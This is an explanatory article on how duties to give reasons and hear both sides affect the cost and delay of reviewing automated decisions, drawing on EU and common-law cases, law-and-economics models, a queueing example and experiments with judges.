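# Explanation requirements in the review of AI decisions: their effect on cost and delay

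## What is required, and how cost and delay are measured

Government agencies and companies use automated systems to decide who receives a benefit, who gets credit and whose posts stay online. A person who loses by such a decision can often ask for a review by a company appeals panel, a dispute body of the kind that now hears social media cases, a tribunal or a regulator. These are all *review bodies*, meaning bodies that re-examine decisions an automated system made or helped to make, or that supervise those who run such systems. Explanation requirements are the rules on how much of their reasoning these bodies and the organisations they check must disclose, and whom they must hear before deciding. Writing reasons and hearing people take staff time, but lawmakers have mostly had to guess how much, and whether catching errors or avoiding appeals later saves some of that time.

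### One refusal and its reviews

Suppose a claimant applies online for a heating allowance. The agency's system compares her application with tax records, and a minute later the website shows only that she is not entitled. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares how European and other legal systems would treat almost the same message. In nearly all of them the refusal is unlawful, because without reasons nobody can check whether it is correct.

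The starting point in English law has long been that officials have no general duty to give reasons, as Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) recounts. Statutes and case law have since come to require reasons in many cases. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), cite an appeal judge's view that the courts are moving towards expecting reasons unless withholding them is properly justified.

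*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes Australia's review system as a guide for contesting algorithmic decisions. Suppose Rosa lives there. Good practice is for the agency to warn her before an adverse decision and let her respond. Afterwards the agency notifies her of the result and of how to seek review, and she may request a *statement of reasons*. This written account should set out the agency's findings on material questions of fact, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision, including the rule applied. In a short statement, the agency tells Rosa that her application failed because tax records put her income at 2,300 a month, above the ceiling of 2,000. She sees at once that the records wrongly counted a one-off back payment as regular income.

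Rosa complains to the agency, and an officer re-examines the case. Rosa must now give an explanation too, and the officer must give her an answer about the back payment. If the agency corrects its decision at any point from here until an outside review body rules, that is an *early resolution*, and no outside body has to write anything.

The agency upholds its decision, so Rosa goes to a tribunal for merits review. The tribunal considers the facts, law and policy, and can replace the agency's decision with its own. The agency must explain to the tribunal what its system did with the tax data. If the agency sends nothing, some review bodies will issue a *default decision*, ruling for one side because the other did not supply what the body needed. Otherwise the tribunal decides the case and, where the law requires it to give reasons, must explain its decision to both Rosa and the agency.

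A *downstream appeal* is a further challenge to the tribunal's ruling, usually in court. The court decides only whether the process was lawful, so it can order a new decision but cannot award Rosa her allowance. At this stage the judges examine the tribunal's reasoning, and a tribunal that expects this will probably write more, and more defensively, than Rosa needs.

### Explaining the software and explaining the decision

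In a second version of the example, the agency's system no longer applies an income ceiling. It uses machine learning to score each application for risk and refuses those above a threshold. An engineer may be able to show that Rosa's recent change of address and irregular earnings raised her score. That is a *model explanation*, an account of how an AI system produced its output. It may be accurate and still fail as a statement of reasons, because it includes no rule under which moving house disqualifies an applicant. The income-ceiling letter gave the full legal ground but no information about the software.

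Lyons and her co-authors doubt that a "black box" system, or an official using one, could easily produce the contents of a statement of reasons. Some legal systems require both kinds of explanation in one document. Ferrari Zumbini reports that in the Netherlands the reasons for an automated decision must cover the role of the algorithm, the choices about input data, and the link between data and outcome.

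Cost also depends on when the reasons must be given. English law, and to some extent American law, lets an authority add reasons after being sued. Italian law would annul the unexplained decision even if the authority added reasons later. Under the more lenient rule, an agency can write reasons only for the few people who go to court, but everyone else must decide whether to challenge a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

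### What the EU's highest court accepted

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to supply it. The firm claimed trade secrecy, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The firm had told CK that certain socio-demographic data carried equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment the operator had relied on.

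The firm disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which enforces such orders, declined to act, so CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the firm actually owed her. The expert's minimum was demanding:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

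The expert wanted another list to check accuracy, showing scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not use either. The explanation must let her understand which of her data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the system used them. The Court said that the Vienna court *could* find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, but it did not say this would always be enough. The firm must also explain the gap between the good score it reported and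 the bad one it produced, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

This both reduces and adds to cost. The Court asked for a shorter document than the expert had asked for, but somebody who understands the model still has to work out which facts mattered and state them plainly. Trade secrets add work for the review body. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case, so Austria cannot keep its rule excluding access in such cases as a matter of course. The authority or court therefore has to read and assess confidential technical material, some of which the complainant may never see.

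The judgment requires the company to explain how a score came about, but leaves open how fully a tribunal must justify its own rulings. It may still affect other firms quickly and cheaply. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### A ladder of procedures

A tribunal with Rosa's file in front of it can do a little or a great deal.

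| Procedure | What the tribunal does before deciding | What Rosa receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | Checks the file | "Refusal upheld" |
| Summary decision | Checks the file | The income figure, the ceiling, and a sentence on the back payment |
| Documents-only review | Reads papers from Rosa and the agency, without a hearing | Reasons, brief or full |
| Full reasons after a written exchange | Shows each side the other's papers and takes replies | Findings on every disputed fact, with the evidence and the rule |
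| Full reasons after a hearing | Does all this and also hears both sides in person | The same, with an account of what people said at the hearing |

A *summary decision* is a decision with brief reasons, issued instead of a full one. The bottom two rows describe *adversarial procedure*, in which each side sees the other's case and may answer it before the decision. Under *inquisitorial procedure*, the decision-maker gathers the evidence instead of relying on opposing sides to bring it.

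The table simplifies by suggesting a single scale from light to heavy. The length of the reasons and the way a body hears the parties are separate choices. A tribunal could let Rosa and the agency argue for a whole morning and then announce the result in one sentence, or it could obtain the payroll records itself, hear nobody, and write fifteen pages. A documents-only review is adversarial if the parties respond to each other's papers, and otherwise not. Reforms tend to change several of these features together, and a before-and-after comparison then cannot show whether the writing or the hearing caused the delay.

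English planning law does not concern AI, but it shows a legislature expanding and then narrowing a duty to explain decisions. Between 2003 and 2013 councils had to give summary reasons for all planning decisions, and Parliament then dropped the duty for approvals, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal judges quash football stadium permission over failure to give reasons* (2017). The case involved a 3,000-seat stadium planned for protected Green Belt land. Council officers advised against it, councillors approved it without giving reasons, and a local resident took the case to the Court of Appeal and won. Writing a paragraph of reasons would have cost far less than the litigation. This is only one case, however, and a full comparison of costs would also include the many unexplained approvals that nobody challenged.

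British judges have made the same point about hearings. In *Osborn*, a 2013 case on when the Parole Board must hear a prisoner in person before deciding on release or transfer, the Supreme Court reversed a drift towards decisions on paper. UKSC Blog's *Case comment R Osborn v Parole Board* quotes the court's remark that procedures with an immediate cost, if they improve decisions, are "in reality less costly than they may appear". This claim about money may well be right, but the remark includes no figure.

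### What the reasons are for

How much explanation a review body should give depends on what the reasons are for. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, describes the duty to give reasons as designed both to let the losing party challenge the decision and to let courts review it. These purposes require different documents. Rosa can mount a challenge with two lines of explanation if they are the right ones, but a judge needs the findings and the evidence behind them.

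Having to write reasons may also make officials more careful. An official who has to explain in writing why Rosa's back payment counts as income may notice that it doesn't. Sarid and Ben-Zvi list the detection of bias and outside scrutiny among the practical benefits of giving reasons. The effect on officials' care presumably depends on writing the reasons before the decision is final, so pasting in a template paragraph afterwards would do little. Whether the effect occurs at all has to be tested experimentally.

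The last purpose is respect. Sarid and Ben-Zvi draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argues that exercising power without giving reasons treats a person as an object and ignores her capacity to reason. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of hearings in *Osborn*, saying that they help the parole board decide and also respect the prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part when he has something useful to contribute. Someone who holds this view will want reasons even where they correct no errors, so a finding that they save no money would not settle whether to require them.

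Some administrative lawyers think automated decisions should meet the same explanation standard as human ones. They point out that a human caseworker must give the rule, the relevant facts and the connection between them, not an account of her brain activity. She must already explain more when the consequences are more serious or her discretion is wider. They also argue that vaguer demands for transparency only make agencies so cautious that they put off systems that would answer people faster and more consistently. They offer no measured delays to support this prediction about how agencies behave.

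Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the comparison with the human mind and the related defence that designers satisfy the duty if they can explain how they built the system. They argue that using predictions nobody can independently verify on receiving them has a moral drawback, though gains in efficiency may sometimes outweigh it. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* takes a milder view, treating the existing EU duty as a useful starting point that leaves several aspects unclear for AI.

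Much of this disagreement depends on why Rosa was refused. If her income exceeds a ceiling, the ordinary standard works and the software hardly matters. If the only reason was a risk score, an official can still write conventional-looking reasons, but they may not be the reasons she was refused, and the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Finding out what that procedure was may require an expert, as it did in Vienna. When it does, reviewing an automated decision costs more than reviewing a human one.

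### Counting time and money

*Handling time* is the time staff spend working on a case. *Elapsed time* is the calendar time from complaint to decision, including waiting. If Rosa's tribunal spends five hours on her case over twenty weeks, four more hours of writing would nearly double the handling time but delay her result by only about half a day. The delay would be longer if every case ahead of hers also took four more hours. Giving the agency three weeks to reply to her papers would add three weeks to the elapsed time but perhaps twenty minutes to the handling time. Longer reasons should therefore show up first in handling time, and adversarial exchange in elapsed time.

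CK's case shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of work. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the Court of Justice's judgment, which the Vienna court then had to apply. The Court of Justice had the case for just under three years, but the case was suspended for fourteen months of that time, first while the judges finished another credit-scoring case and then while the Vienna court confirmed that it still wanted an answer. The judgment gives these dates but no staff hours, so the cost of deciding the explanation issue can't be calculated from it.

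Several parties bear the costs of a review. The review body pays for salaries, hearing rooms and sometimes experts. The organisation that made the decision pays people to retrieve records, question engineers and draft replies. The complainant pays fees and gives up evenings, and Rosa also goes without the allowance while she waits. Others can also incur costs. In CK's case, the Spanish, Dutch and Polish governments and the European Commission all submitted observations and could not recover the expense.

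*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, some of which raised concerns about cost and delay. Adobe warned that compulsory internal review could be a heavy burden on small firms. Other submissions described going to court as expensive, inefficient and dependent on underfunded and overworked legal aid organisations. One university group feared that a surge of objections would slow decision-making and leave people in hardship while they waited. These are expectations rather than measurements, and most of the submissions came from academics and the private sector.

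A procedure can look cheap because someone else bears the cost. A default decision saves the review body the work of weighing evidence, but if the decision is wrong, the party that failed to reply bears the loss. If agencies start conceding easy cases early, the tribunal is left with harder ones, and its average handling time rises even though it handles cases of similar difficulty as quickly as before. A tribunal that stops measuring cost and delay on the day it rules will also miss later appeals, where the savings promised in *Osborn* would have to appear.

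## Theory: what economics and queueing predict

The judges in *Osborn* claimed that a procedure with an immediate cost may save money later. Whether it does depends on how many mistakes it prevents and how much each would have cost. An American economist and the US Supreme Court set out very similar versions of that comparison in the 1970s. Neither version explains how a little extra work can cause a long wait, but a simple queueing model does.

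### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In 1976 the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing at which he could present evidence. The Court held that it could. The official summary of *Mathews v. Eldridge* lists three factors that determine how much procedure the constitutional guarantee of due process requires:

- the private interest that the official action will affect
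- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would take

Eldridge could still have a hearing after his payments stopped. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, a claimant who won that hearing received everything the government had withheld. The harm from a wrongful decision was therefore the loss of the money during the wait, and any hardship that followed. On this reasoning, the case for postponing hearings until after payments stop gets weaker as the queue for them gets longer. Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

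The test comes from American constitutional law and covers government hearings, so it does not govern how a private company explains a credit refusal. But anyone can ask about the "probable value" of a written statement of reasons in the same way. The harder problem is that the Court did not weight the factors, so two judges could agree on every fact in Eldridge's case and still disagree on whether he should have had a hearing before his benefits stopped.

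### Adding up errors and process

Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, proposed that procedure should aim to minimise the sum of two costs, both measured in money. *Error costs* are the losses to society when a court or agency gets a case wrong, and *direct costs* are the time and expense of running the process. Spending another dollar on process to avoid 99 cents' worth of errors would therefore be a waste.

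Posner applied this to the question of whether an agency should have to give a trial-type hearing to people facing deportation or the loss of a licence. His method is to multiply the probability of an error by its cost, estimate how much the product would rise without a hearing, and compare that increase with the cost of the hearing. The elements nearly match those in *Mathews*: the private interest sets the cost of an error, the safeguard's value is how much it lowers the probability of error, and the government's interest is mostly the direct cost of the procedure. Posner thought a hearing would often cost little, and he conceded that such calculations would rarely produce more than crude approximations.

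The same method gives a condition for requiring reasons. Suppose a review body spends C on each case. It gets a fraction e of cases wrong, and each error does harm h. A fraction a of its rulings go to a downstream appeal, and each appeal costs everyone involved a total of k. The expected cost of a case is then C + e·h + a·k. Now suppose that full reasons add r to the cost of each case and change the error rate to e′ and the appeal rate to a′. The total falls if

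r < (e − e′)·h + (a − a′)·k

The extra cost per case must be less than the fall in the error rate times the harm per error, plus the fall in the appeal rate times the cost per appeal.

In this example with invented numbers, giving reasons costs 40 per case and lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points and the appeal rate by 5. Each appeal costs 600.

| Per case | Harm of 1,000 per error | Harm of 200 per error |
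|---|---|---|
| Saved through fewer errors | 20 | 4 |
| Saved through fewer appeals | 30 | 30 |
| Total benefit | 50 | 34 |
| Cost of the reasons | 40 | 40 |

Giving reasons is worthwhile when an error would do harm of more than 500, so it is worthwhile at 1,000 but not at 200. It can therefore make sense to give full reasons for stopping somebody's income and a summary decision for removing a comment, even if full reasons would take equally long to write in both cases.

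The example also shows why a review body that looks only at its own budget might resist a duty that is worth having. The body pays the 40 on every case, while the courts and the parties save the 30 on appeals, and the 20 goes to people who would otherwise have suffered from a wrong decision.

### What the simple condition leaves out

Fewer appeals are not always a saving, because a letter may wrongly persuade some people to give up. Suppose that one in five of the avoided appeals would have corrected an error. Errors then stand in 1 case out of 100, at a cost of 1,000 each. This reduces the benefit from 50 to 40 per case, and giving reasons only just breaks even. Reasons could also increase appeals by showing people what to challenge, although appeals rose in some tribunals after they cut their reasons. Evidence is needed to establish whether reasons increase or reduce appeals.

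Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, adds that any imperfect improvement in accuracy also causes mistakes in some cases that the cruder system happened to get right. The fall of 2 points in the example should therefore be a net figure. If giving reasons corrected 3 decisions in 100 but made 1 wrong that would have been right, for instance because an official switched to an answer that was easier to defend on paper, the net fall would be 2. Kaplow would also weigh wrongly refused and wrongly paid allowances separately, since they do different amounts of harm.

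Kaplow's broader argument is that counting correct rulings is a poor way to judge how well a legal system works. A court could eliminate its errors by hearing no cases. In practice, a more accurate but more expensive procedure may discourage some people from bringing a claim, and whoever wronged them then escapes liability. If Rosa's tribunal asked claimants for three rounds of written replies, some would probably drop out. The tribunal's error rate in the cases it decided might fall while more wrongful refusals went uncorrected.

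A further benefit is missing from the condition, because a review can change how an agency or company decides later cases. Kaplow explores this with accidents. A careless driver can foresee roughly how badly he might hurt someone, but he cannot know the earnings of the person he will hit. Measuring this victim's lost wages exactly is expensive and will not make anybody drive more carefully. Where people can foresee the harm they cause in a particular case, accuracy does improve their behaviour. (Exact awards also have some value as insurance, since an uninsured person needs more money after a large loss than after a small one.)

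This suggests that the content of a review body's reasons matters more than their length. If a ruling explains that the agency's system treats one-off back payments as regular income, the agency can fix the problem for every claimant. Eight pages on what Rosa earned each month would not help it do that, although she may well want them. The benefit of preventing future errors could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation, but nobody can count those errors from a single case file.

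Posner's framework can also accommodate goals other than efficiency, provided that someone assigns a value to the harm of failing to achieve them. This condition is hard to meet for people who think officials owe reasons as a matter of respect. They could count respect as a benefit of giving reasons, but they would have to decide its value before doing the calculation.

### How ten minutes of work becomes two and a half days of waiting

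Under the condition, giving reasons adds a fixed cost per case. The delay it adds is not fixed, because each case also holds up the ones behind it.

Consider a review body with a single decision-maker. Cases arrive at random, on average λ of them a day, and she can decide μ a day when she has work. Call μ her capacity. If the queue is stable, it must grow from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back again. That gives λ·p(n) = μ·p(n+1), where p(n) is the share of the time during which n cases are on hand. Each additional case in the queue is therefore less likely by the factor λ/μ. Averaging over all queue lengths gives λ/(μ − λ) cases on hand. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time a case spends with the body:

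average elapsed time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 cases arrive a day and capacity is 10. The average elapsed time is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If the law then requires full reasons, which add 20% to handling time, capacity falls to 10/1.2, or 8.33 cases a day, and the average elapsed time rises to 1/(8.33 − 8), or three days. In an eight-hour working day, handling time rises from 48 minutes to just under 58, so less than ten minutes' extra work on each case adds two and a half days to the average claimant's wait.

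| Extra handling time per case | Capacity (cases a day) | Share of the day spent working | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 5% | 9.52 | 84% | 0.66 days |
| 10% | 9.09 | 88% | 0.92 days |
| 20% | 8.33 | 96% | 3 days |
| 24% | 8.06 | 99.2% | 15.5 days |
| 25% | 8 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The decision-maker's idle time explains the pattern. Cases arrive in bunches, which she clears in quiet spells. As her spare capacity shrinks from 2 cases a day to a third of a case, she takes much longer to recover from a busy morning. With 25% extra handling time she has no spare capacity, and the backlog never settles at a steady level. At 30% she falls behind by about 0.3 cases a day, or about 77 cases over a year of 250 working days.

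The same reform would barely affect a body with plenty of slack. If only 5 cases arrived a day, the extra 20% would lengthen the average elapsed time from 0.2 days to 0.3. This is one reason to be careful when comparing tribunals, since the same duty to give reasons could look harmless in one and disastrous in another only because the second was already close to its limit.

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently of each other, that handling times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), that one person takes the cases in order, and that nobody gives up waiting. Relaxing these assumptions changes the numbers more than the overall pattern. If every case took exactly the same time, for example, the average would rise from 0.3 days to about 1.6 instead of from 0.5 to 3. Real review bodies have many staff and measure their queues in weeks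 or months, so the absolute figures here don't apply to them. The formula also leaves out any time the rules give the parties to reply, which adds to the delay.

Adding staff can undo the effect. If the body can add staff time in small increments, 20% more restores capacity to 10 cases a day and the wait to half a day. A second full-time decision-maker sharing the same queue would reduce the average wait to about 0.16 days, well below the original half day, but would cost a full extra salary. A legislature that imposes a duty to give reasons will probably lengthen delays unless it also pays for the extra hours.

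Writing full reasons only in selected cases adds less delay. If the body does so in a quarter of its cases, average handling time rises by 5% instead of 20%, and elapsed time is about two-thirds of a day. Clearer explanations from the agency can also help by resolving some disputes early. If they reduce arrivals from 8 a day to 7, elapsed time falls from three days to three-quarters of a day, even with full reasons in every case. This assumes that the remaining cases are no harder than those resolved early, but they may be.

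People also react to the length of the queue. Posner compares appointing more judges to building a new motorway, which fills up again as it attracts drivers who used to travel some other way. When courts get faster, fewer litigants settle, and some who would have gone to arbitration return to the courts. He is also sceptical about simplifying procedure, because if an agency makes evidence cheaper to submit, the parties may submit more of it, and the proceedings may last just as long.

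He also objects to treating delay as bad in itself. A queue lets a court manage with fewer judges, and delay is justified if that saving exceeds the harm of waiting, which includes evidence getting worse with age. This suggests adding the harm of delay to the condition for requiring reasons. In the first example the benefit was 50 and the cost 40. If reasons also add two and a half days of waiting, they are no longer worth requiring once each day's delay harms the average complainant by more than 4. That is a low threshold for someone without an income, given a total loss of 1,000.

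Posner noticed that American courts made people wait much longer for a jury trial than for a trial by a judge alone, and suspected that this steered them towards the cheaper method. A review body could similarly offer a quick summary decision and a slower one with full reasons. Posner preferred charging a fee for the more expensive option, because willingness to pay would show how much people wanted it. But benefit claimants' willingness to pay would also depend on how much money they had.

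### Two opposing sides: waste or better evidence

On the duty to hear both sides, economists disagree about whether opposing parties waste effort or produce better evidence.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversary proceedings were largely waste. In a passage quoted in Club Troppo's *Common law versus civil law* (2008), he observes that someone who is trying to mislead supplies much of the resources in these proceedings. He preferred the inquisitorial tradition of continental Europe, and a chapter in his *Law and Economics* is titled "Why I Prefer Napoléon". His underlying complaint is about rent-seeking, which is effort people spend on capturing existing wealth instead of creating more.

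Kaplow's analysis of evidence shows that this waste can occur even when nobody lies. Suppose a tribunal is about to award 1,000 in damages. The claimant would spend up to 99 on evidence that raises the award by 100, and the defendant would spend up to 99 on evidence that lowers it by 100. If both spend 99 and their evidence cancels out, they have spent 198 and the award is still 1,000. Each acted sensibly, because each counted the full 100 as a gain, but society gains only to the extent that a more accurate award improves behaviour or insurance.

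Kaplow suggests that a tribunal could respond by limiting experts, using fixed tables of damages, or committing to ignore small differences. In his example, proof of the exact loss costs 50 but is worth having only if the loss differs from the average of 1,000 by more than 200. The tribunal therefore announces that it will award 1,000 for any loss between 800 and 1,200, and nobody pays to prove a loss in that range. This argument supports a lighter procedure even when all the additional evidence would be true.

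In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make the best-known case for using opposing parties. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the mechanism in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision-maker needs evidence for and against a proposal and hires people to look for it. She cannot verify how hard they search or prove to an outsider what they found, so she can only base their pay on the decision.

Suppose that a search for evidence on either side of a decision costs the searcher 10 and has a one-in-two chance of success. A single investigator is paid only if his evidence moves the decision away from the status quo. If he searches one side, he has a one-in-two chance of being paid. If he searches both, his chance is still one in two, because evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place. The second search would cost him 10 without raising his expected pay, so he skips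 it. Suppose instead that the decision-maker hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each 40 if the decision goes her way. An advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens one time in four. Her expected pay is therefore 10, just enough to cover her search, so the decision-maker gets both searches done.

This argument and Tullock's make different assumptions about honesty. In the version that Beniers and colleagues analyse, the searchers can neither forge nor hide evidence, whereas Tullock assumes that one of the two sides is trying to deceive. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how easily the review body can check what it receives, and laboratory tests of adversarial procedure are directly relevant to this question.

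Beniers and colleagues add an argument about whether to hear the two sides together or in turn. Once one advocate has found strong evidence, her opponent can at best restore the status quo. He will stop searching unless that outcome is also rewarded, but then the reward will sometimes go to people who did nothing. Hearing the sides in turn avoids this problem, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. However, it makes the decision slower or, if time is short, produces less evidence. A complaint followed by a written reply has the same structure, although real complainants already have a reason to get a refusal set aside.

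Other models favour having opposing parties present the evidence, for different reasons. In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure is better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, find that appeals are a better check on a self-interested decision-maker when the evidence comes from the parties rather than from an independent investigator. If Rosa gave the tribunal her payroll records herself, she will know if its ruling ignores them and can raise that on appeal.

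Almost all of this work concerns how evidence is gathered. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz divide adversarial justice into a stage where the parties provide information and a stage where the court decides, and note that much of the economic literature comparing the two systems concentrates on the first stage. Writing reasons belongs to the second, so a finding that adversarial procedure produces better evidence is not an argument for longer rulings.

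### When the company holds the data

The case of CK, the Austrian customer refused a phone contract, does not fit either model very well. The credit-scoring firm had the formula, the data and the people who understood them. Dewatripont and Tirole's mechanism needs two sides that can each find evidence at reasonable expense, and CK had no way to search the firm's systems. Tullock's complaint about duplicated effort hardly applies, since CK could do very little. His worry about misleading evidence applies more strongly, because nobody could contradict the firm.

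The stakes were also unequal. CK stood to gain a cheap phone contract, while the firm was presumably defending a scoring method it used on many other people, and could justify spending far more than the case was worth to her. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains) models a similar imbalance in criminal trials. In the model, the adversarial system is always cheaper for a given level of justice. But private wealth limits how much each side can investigate, which can lead to poor justice and large inequalities, so an inquisitorial system in which the state controls the spending may still be better.

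Disclosure can partly make up for the weaknesses of the adversarial procedure. Once CK had something to compare, she discovered that the firm's two accounts of her creditworthiness contradicted each other. Giving complainants their data and a usable explanation makes their search easier, which is a reason for the duty to explain whether or not it improves the final ruling.

A review body can also put the burden of proof on the company. Posner recommends placing it on whichever side can produce the evidence more cheaply. He cites a case in which a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery, and the court left the hospital staff to explain what had happened. The same logic supports a default decision against a company that has the records and sends nothing. Beniers and colleagues, discussing earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts, describe how a sophisticated decision-maker draws conclusions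 from what a party conceals. To draw such conclusions, the review body must know that the records exist, but it doesn't have to understand the software. A company's silence proves very little if the company may have stayed silent because answering would cost more than the case is worth.

If the dispute is about the model itself, an inquiry by the review body will often be the best option. Posner gives the example of 100 identical claims worth $10 each that would each cost $50 to pursue. No one would sue alone, but most of the legal work is the same in every case, so a joint action costs much less than 100 separate ones. Similarly, one expert report could serve every complaint about a single scoring system, whereas separate exchanges between each complainant and the company would repeat the same technical argument.

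Most real complaints combine several kinds of question, and the models favour a different procedure for each:

| What the parties dispute | Who can find out most cheaply | Procedure that the models favour |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a payment to the complainant was a one-off | The complainant | She sees the company's papers and answers them |
| Which of her data the system used | The company | The company must prove it, and risks a default decision if it sends nothing |
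| Whether the system scores people like her wrongly | An expert with access to the system | The review body investigates once for all similar complaints |

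## Controlled experiments on written reasons, opposing sides and explained AI advice

The condition for requiring reasons depends on how far reasons or a hearing lower the error rate. Experimenters can measure this by planting a fact that ought not to matter and seeing whether it changes the decision. They can also time people, but few have. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure and found that researchers had studied whether the facts came out and whether the decision was accurate, but had neglected the cost of a trial.

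### Judges who wrote before they decided

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested reason-writing on 145 serving judges from Zhejiang Province, China, whose average age was 34. The judges decided two short written cases on their own laptops and phones during a training course in 2016. An earlier version of the paper, in Liu's dissertation, also reports how long they took.

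In the first case, three men rob a woman of 80,360 yuan. She chases their motorcycle in her car and hits it, and one of the men dies. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter, and to pass sentence. Some judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. The bribe had no legal bearing on self-defence, so any effect it had on the sentence was bias.

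Liu randomly assigned the judges to three procedures. One group decided straight away. Another first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. The third had to think for at least a minute before they could continue on the website.

| | Decided at once | Wrote reasons first | Paused first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence if told of the bribe | 2.04 years | 0.96 years | 0.98 years |
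| Average sentence if not told | 0.74 years | 0.62 years | 0.65 years |
| Difference | 1.30 years | 0.34 years | 0.33 years |
| Average time before deciding | 206 seconds | 322 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Average confidence in the decision | 71.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |

Writing took 116 seconds longer and removed about three-quarters of the difference in sentences. That is a large benefit for two minutes' work, but the evidence is weak. Each procedure had only 40 to 50 judges, and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level in the writing group and just missed that level in the pausing group.

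The verdicts are less clear. Among judges who decided at once, 71% of those told about the bribe convicted, compared with 56% of the others. The figures were 57% and 60% in the writing group, but 62% and 48% in the pausing group, a gap nearly as wide as among judges who decided at once. None of these differences was statistically significant.

If pausing really works as well as writing, a review body could get most of the gain in accuracy with 78 extra seconds instead of 116, and without producing a document. Rosa would then get a more careful decision but could not check it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for making officials think before they decide than for sending people full reasons.

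In the second case, a waiter whose wages are three months late steals 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Some judges also read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which under Chinese law calls for a longer sentence. These judges added roughly a year whichever procedure they followed, so writing did not make them ignore a legally relevant fact. Judges who wrote took 239 seconds, compared with 112 for those who paused and 81 for those who decided at once.

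The two cases show the problem with a universal duty to write reasons. Writing nearly tripled the time spent on the theft case without improving the result, because the quick decisions already treated the earlier conviction as the law required. A review body can't easily identify in advance which files contain something like the bribe, so it would have to spend the extra time on both kinds of case.

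The time figure for the theft case may also be too low. Liu reports sentences from 49 judges who decided at once and 46 who paused, but from only 36 who wrote. If some judges gave up when they saw that they had to write, those who remained were probably more willing or faster writers.

In the self-defence case, the judges made notes for and against each verdict, which nobody affected by the case would read. Zenker (2018) used a similar instruction in a pilot study with Swedish professional and lay judges, and treated it as a technique for reducing bias. A statement of reasons differs from such notes because it defends one result to a reader who may challenge it. The judges in the theft case wrote something closer to this, since they had to explain why they thought a particular sentence appropriate, but that case contained no bias for the writing to remove.

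### Reasons written after the decision

Officials often decide first and write their reasons afterwards, and the experiments give less support to this practice. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. According to Liu's account, the judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant. After reaching a verdict, they wrote reasons that discussed precedent and policy but did not mention his character.

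Somebody reading those reasons could not have found the bias. In further experiments with Chinese judges, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision that an improper factor has influenced. This matters for the savings from downstream appeals because an appeal court that sees only the written reasons can correct a misreading of the law but will probably miss the judge's dislike of the defendant.

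Having someone else write the reasons may be worse still. In the last study in Liu's published article, judges delegated the writing, much as some judges leave opinions to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. One explanation is that a judge who has to defend her first impression in writing may discover that the defence doesn't work (American judges say that an opinion "won't write"), whereas reading someone else's competent defence makes her surer of it.

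Liu and Li (2024) expected the same problem when a judge makes a decision, an AI system drafts the reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. The concern is still serious for any review body that wants to meet a duty to give reasons cheaply, because delegating the draft saves the time a judge would have spent questioning her own decision.

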